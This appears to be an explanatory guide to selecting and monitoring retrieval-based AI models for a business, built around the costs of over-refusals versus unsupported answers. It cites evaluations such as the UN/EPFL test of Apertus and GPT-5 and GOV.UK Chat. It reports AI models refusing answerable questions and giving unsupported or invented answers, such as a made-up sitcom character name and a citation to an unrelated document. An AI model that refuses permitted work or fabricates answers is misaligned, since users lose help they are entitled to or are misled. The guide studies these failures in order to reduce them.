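A firm that buys a finished model usually can't find out how its maker trained it. But it can measure which mistakes the model makes on the firm's own questions and work out how much harm each kind does.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the retrieved documents answer 700 of them. Model A declines to answer 25% of those 700 and answers 5% of the other 300. Model B declines to answer 5% of the 700 and answers 30% of the 300.

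| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusals | 175 | 35 | A makes 140 more |
| Unsupported answers | 15 | 90 | A makes 75 fewer |

If an unsupported answer is *k* times as bad as an over-refusal, A is better when 75 × *k* > 140, that is, when *k* is more than about 1.9.

Now suppose the firm improves its retriever, so that the documents answer 900 of the questions. With the same error rates, A makes 225 over-refusals and B makes 45, while A gives 5 unsupported answers and B gives 30. A is then better only if 25 × *k* > 180, so the threshold rises to 7.2. For any share *s* of answerable questions, A is better if:

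*k* > 0.20 × *s* / (0.25 × (1 − *s*))

Here 0.20 is the difference between the two over-refusal rates and 0.25 is the difference between the missed-refusal rates.

Brindle's might estimate that an over-refusal costs £4 in staff time and an unsupported answer costs £20 in refunds and apologies, so *k* is 5. If 700 questions are answerable, A's mistakes cost £1,000 and B's cost £1,940. If 900 are answerable, A's still cost £1,000 but B's cost £780. Retrieval quality therefore affects which model is best even when each model's error rates stay the same, so a firm that replaces its retriever should compare the models again. The error rates may change too, since a better retriever may find passages that look more like an answer even when there isn't one.

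The estimate of *k* can be rough, since in each case a clinic's choice stays the same for any value between 20 and 100. But one value of *k* rarely suits every question. A wrong drug dose is more serious than a wrong opening time, so the two kinds of question need separate calculations, and perhaps separate models.

The example also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. A misread refund period harms the customer as much as an invented one, so a real calculation should count those errors too and give them the same weight as invented answers.

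### Running the selection

1. **Set the costs first.** If the firm chooses *k* after seeing the results, it can justify almost any model.
2. **Sample real questions.** Search logs and call-center records show what people ask and how they phrase it. A random sample also gives an estimate of *s*. Rare but dangerous questions need extra items, with their results reported separately.
3. **Freeze the contexts**, and have a person label whether the saved passages answer each question.
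4. **Run every candidate** with the same small set of prompts, several times each. Record the price and the response time as well.
5. **Read the failures by hand**, along with a sample of the apparent successes.
6. **Calculate the cost** for each model, and repeat the calculation with higher and lower values of *k* and *s*. If the winner keeps changing, the choice can rest on price or speed.
7. **Save everything** and rerun the test after any change to the model version or the prompt.

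Reading the failures often reveals problems that a different model wouldn't solve. In one pilot, the developers of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for answering questions from official guidance, reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), some users received no answer because of how they had phrased the question. The developers let the assistant ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

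Speed can also rule out a candidate. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Its users accepted this wait but were more satisfied when the developers simulated faster replies.

### Testing again after a change

An update can raise a model's average score and still break questions that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term negative flip for a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

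negative flip rate = negative flips / questions the old model got right

Suppose the old model gets 420 of 500 test questions right, counting correct refusals, and the new one gets 430. The new model may have fixed 30 errors and introduced 20 others, a negative flip rate of 4.8%. If most of those 20 are about faulty goods, Brindle's has a serious problem that doesn't show in the average. The paper's title indicates that no signal reliably predicts which questions will flip, so the firm has to run them to find out.

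A model's behavior may also change without a new version name. In a small manual test of Claude models on programming tasks, Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, although one failure could easily be chance. Rerunning the same few dozen questions every week would at least catch large changes.

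A new model version may also need a new prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a company, runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until all of them pass. Tursio then runs separate regression tests on its current workload. These are essential because a prompt rewritten until it passes certain tasks may work only on those tasks. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure shortened the work to a couple of weeks.

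The retriever and the judge model need the same treatment. *RAGFlip* (2026) sorts queries into those that a new retriever preserves, fixes and breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measures how often a newer model loses an ability that its predecessor had when judging search results. With one prompt, the rate was 2.3% for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but some larger model changes caused severe losses. A second prompt gave much higher rates for nearly all model families. A firm that has to change its judge should score the saved replies with both the old and new judges, so that it doesn't mistake a stricter judge for a worse answering model.

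### The United Nations evaluation

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) and the Swiss university EPFL tested a retrieval-based assistant before its public release (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*). The assistant answers questions from World Bank documents using Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model that UNICC chose partly because it is transparent and an institution can run it under its own control. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-5 in the same retrieval set-up.

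UNICC's specification requires the assistant to refuse questions outside its documents. The evaluators tested this with 200 general trivia questions and 496 borderline questions, which are on the documents' subjects but have no answer in them. A language model wrote the borderline questions by altering facts from the documents and asking about the altered versions. Three search models then searched the whole collection for answers to the 624 candidates, and the evaluators removed the 128 for which a judge found an answer in any of the three sets of results.

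| Questions | Apertus declined (%) | GPT-5 declined (%) | Apertus correct (%) | GPT-5 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 496 borderline | 22.6 | 72.2 | – | – |
| 200 off-topic | 35.0 | 86.5 | – | – |
| 189 answerable from one document | 4.5 | 4.8 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| 136 answerable, many from several passages | 1.1 | 0.4 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

Apertus trailed GPT-5 by 49.6 points on the borderline questions and 51.5 points on the off-topic ones. The two declined a similarly small number of answerable questions, so there is no trade-off like the one between models A and B, and no plausible value of *k* would favor Apertus. An institution might still choose Apertus to control its own system, but it would then need another way to deal with the unsupported answers.

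Some of those answers would be hard for a user to detect. When asked about a livestock project in Nigeria that the collection doesn't cover, Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a real document. In another case, it said the documents didn't name a character in a British sitcom, then invented the name "Martin Plimpington".

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain. The judge for refusals of out-of-scope questions agreed with a human annotator on 70 of 80 replies. For refusals of answerable questions, the two judges agreed with a person on only 66% and 63% of a 90-reply sample, so the low over-refusal rates are weak evidence. The annotator also found that 2 of 30 borderline questions did have an answer in the source document. The tests used single questions, mostly in English, and one collection of documents.

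Dandapani and colleagues conclude that the gaps appear to come from the training, moderation and retrieval controls around Apertus, not from the base model. Retrieval can't explain much of the difference, since both models had the same set-up. GPT-5's additional safety training is a more likely cause, possibly together with OpenAI's filters, but the test can't separate their effects from those of the model's general ability.

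The results may also be out of date. The GPT-5 version is from August 2025, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a newer Apertus that follows instructions better. Dandapani and colleagues warn that their numbers hold only for the configurations they tested, and that the tests need to be rerun after any change to the model, retrieval or safeguards.

### Checking the evidence before answering

For the borderline questions, Dandapani and colleagues recommend checking the retrieved evidence and having the system abstain when that evidence is weak. They report no test of this check, but Joren and colleagues used human-labeled items to measure how well a language model can make one like it. Their published precision and recall imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 58 of the 62 sufficient contexts and 49 of the 53 insufficient ones.

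Suppose Brindle's puts this check in front of model B, with 700 answerable questions.

| System | Over-refusals | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 175 | 15 |
| Model B | 35 | 90 |
| Model B with the check | About 78 | About 7 |

The combination beats model A on both measures, so a firm should compare whole systems before it rejects a model for answering too readily. But the last row assumes the check and the model make their mistakes independently. If B answered every question the check wrongly let through, the combination would give about 23 unsupported answers, more than A.

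The check also takes time and computing power, and it discards correct answers the model could have given from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining every time the context is insufficient, though losing those answers doesn't matter to a firm that forbids answers from memory.

### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which combines the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. A small statistical model, fitted to questions with known answers, then combines the two signals. In simplified form:

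score = *σ*(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × sufficiency + *b*₂ × confidence)

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, *σ* turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if the score reaches a threshold. With invented weights of −2, 1.5 and 3, three questions might come out like this:

| Context | Confidence | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.5 | 0.73 | Answer | Answer |
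| Insufficient | 0.9 | 0.67 | Answer | Abstain |
| Insufficient | 0.5 | 0.38 | Abstain | Abstain |

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises the accuracy of the answers it gives. A firm can therefore set the threshold according to its costs without retraining the model.

Using sufficiency as well as confidence, rather than confidence alone, improved accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the most cautious settings, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% right overall and the fitted weight for sufficiency was zero.

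The method is designed to produce correct answers, whether or not the retrieved documents support them. In the second row of the example, the system answers from memory at the lower threshold because the model's confidence is high. A firm that needs every answer to come from its documents should first check whether they contain enough information to answer the question, and apply the confidence threshold only to questions that pass.

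A system can also search again when confidence is low, as *AB-RAG* (2026) does. This can recover evidence the first search missed, but Thakur and colleagues found that extra searches also made models abstain less often when there was no answer to find.

### Checking the answer afterwards

A check after generation can catch details the model added to good evidence, such as the five working days in the reply about the kettle. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built a checker that receives the question, the draft answer and the passages. It estimates whether each passage supports or refutes each claim, then combines the estimates into a verdict of supported, refuted or insufficient. Only an answer judged supported goes to the user.

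When the system answered only 30% of the questions, SURE-RAG reduced the share of unsupported answers from 25.9% to 16.4%, or about one in six. The test items were deliberately difficult, so a real system would probably do better, but filtering can mean withholding many answers.

SURE-RAG's performance also varied by task. It beat GPT-4o at judging whether evidence was sufficient, with a macro-F1 of 0.91 to GPT-4o's 0.73, but did much worse at detecting ungrounded answers in HaluBench, a different test set, where its F1 for unsafe answers was only 0.33 to GPT-4o's 0.74. A firm should therefore test a checker on replies from its own system and measure how many good replies the checker blocks.

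GOV.UK Chat blocks unsuitable questions before they reach the model and checks the finished answer before the user sees it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that if the complete guidance isn't available, the assistant can give a partial answer and direct the user to the most relevant page. The final check slows the response. Users liked seeing the start of an answer before the rest was ready, but the developers would have to redesign some of the safeguards to allow this, since a system can't easily withdraw a sentence the user has already read.

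### Handing over to a person

A refusal is much less frustrating if the user can then ask a person, but both right and wrong refusals create work for staff. If 700 of 1,000 questions are answerable, model A makes 175 over-refusals and 285 right refusals, so it would send 460 questions to staff. Model B would send 245. If Brindle's has enough staff for only 300, customers will have to wait with model A, and each refusal will cost more than the original £4.

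The handover should include the question and the retrieved passages, so that staff don't have to start again and can mark cases where the passages contained the answer. These over-refusals can go into the next test set. Staff won't see cases where the model should have refused but didn't, because a customer who receives a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask for help. The firm has to find those by checking a random sample of answered questions.

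GOV.UK Chat doesn't yet hand users over to staff. Its developers plan to connect people to the relevant department's customer support within the same interface.

### When two models disagree

Running two models on every question looks like a cheap way to detect errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. It treats a very improbable answer as a likely error, and the question as one that should go to a stronger model.

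If two models receive the same context and give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and different search results can't be the reason. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. If one answers "30 days" and the other "14 days", one may have misread the page, or two pages may disagree and both models should have reported it. If one answers and the other declines, the first may have answered without support from the documents, or the second may have declined a question they do answer. One model can also contradict itself between runs, so it makes sense to repeat the question before investigating.

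Agreement is harder to interpret. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 0.5%, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept the same 2.5% or so, and disagreement would expose only about half of the better model's errors.

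Correlations of roughly this size are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. But the test paired each claim with its opposite, so half the claims were false, a far larger share than in most real answers.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and rose slightly when they read the activations another way. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so using two better models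 doesn't remove the problem.

Agreement among one model's repeated answers can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of difficult science questions. When at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

None of these tests supplied retrieved documents, so the figures don't carry over directly. Good documents should prevent many shared errors, but a false document can cause one. If the returns page gives 3 days because of the dropped zero, both models may well repeat it. Disagreement can help the evaluator decide which replies a person should read first. Replies on which the models agree still need the check against the documents, and the evaluator should also read a random sample of them.

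### What users and auditors should be told

A user needs to know why a model didn't answer. "I found nothing about this in Brindle's returns pages" is better than "There is no such rule", because the search may have missed the page. Separate messages for missing evidence, conflicting documents, a safety refusal and a technical fault would help the user decide whether to rephrase the question, check the pages, or contact someone. With an empty reply, the user can't tell which of these happened. In the UN evaluation, GPT-5 returned empty replies to between 11% and 29% of the harmful requests in three tests, and one judge counted them as refusals.

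GOV.UK Chat shows new users three messages about what it is for, the need to check its answers, and how it uses their conversations. Its answers link to the guidance. A warning to check everything is not very informative by itself, since few people will check every answer. A system can direct users' attention better by marking partial answers and showing which page each statement comes from.

A general warning doesn't give auditors the figures they need. In October 2025, DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, published a transparency record for GOV.UK Chat that identifies the exact versions of the language model and the embedding model. It describes the evaluation methods and safeguards but gives no refusal or error rates. The Government Digital Service later published an accuracy of 90% and an answer rate of 88%. Those figures are useful, but auditors also need to know how often the assistant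 answers questions that the guidance doesn't answer.

An auditor should be able to obtain:

- the over-refusal and missed-refusal rates, with the number of questions behind each and the share of real questions that the documents answer
- the faithfulness score, the judge that produced it, and how often people agreed with that judge
- separate counts of safety refusals, blocked prompts and empty replies
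- the model version, prompt, retrieval settings and thresholds, with the date of the test and any changes since
- the assumed cost of each mistake, and who decided it
- the saved questions, passages and replies, with personal data removed

The saved replies are the most valuable item on the list because an auditor can use them to check whether the firm would still have chosen the same model under a different definition of refusal or a different cost.
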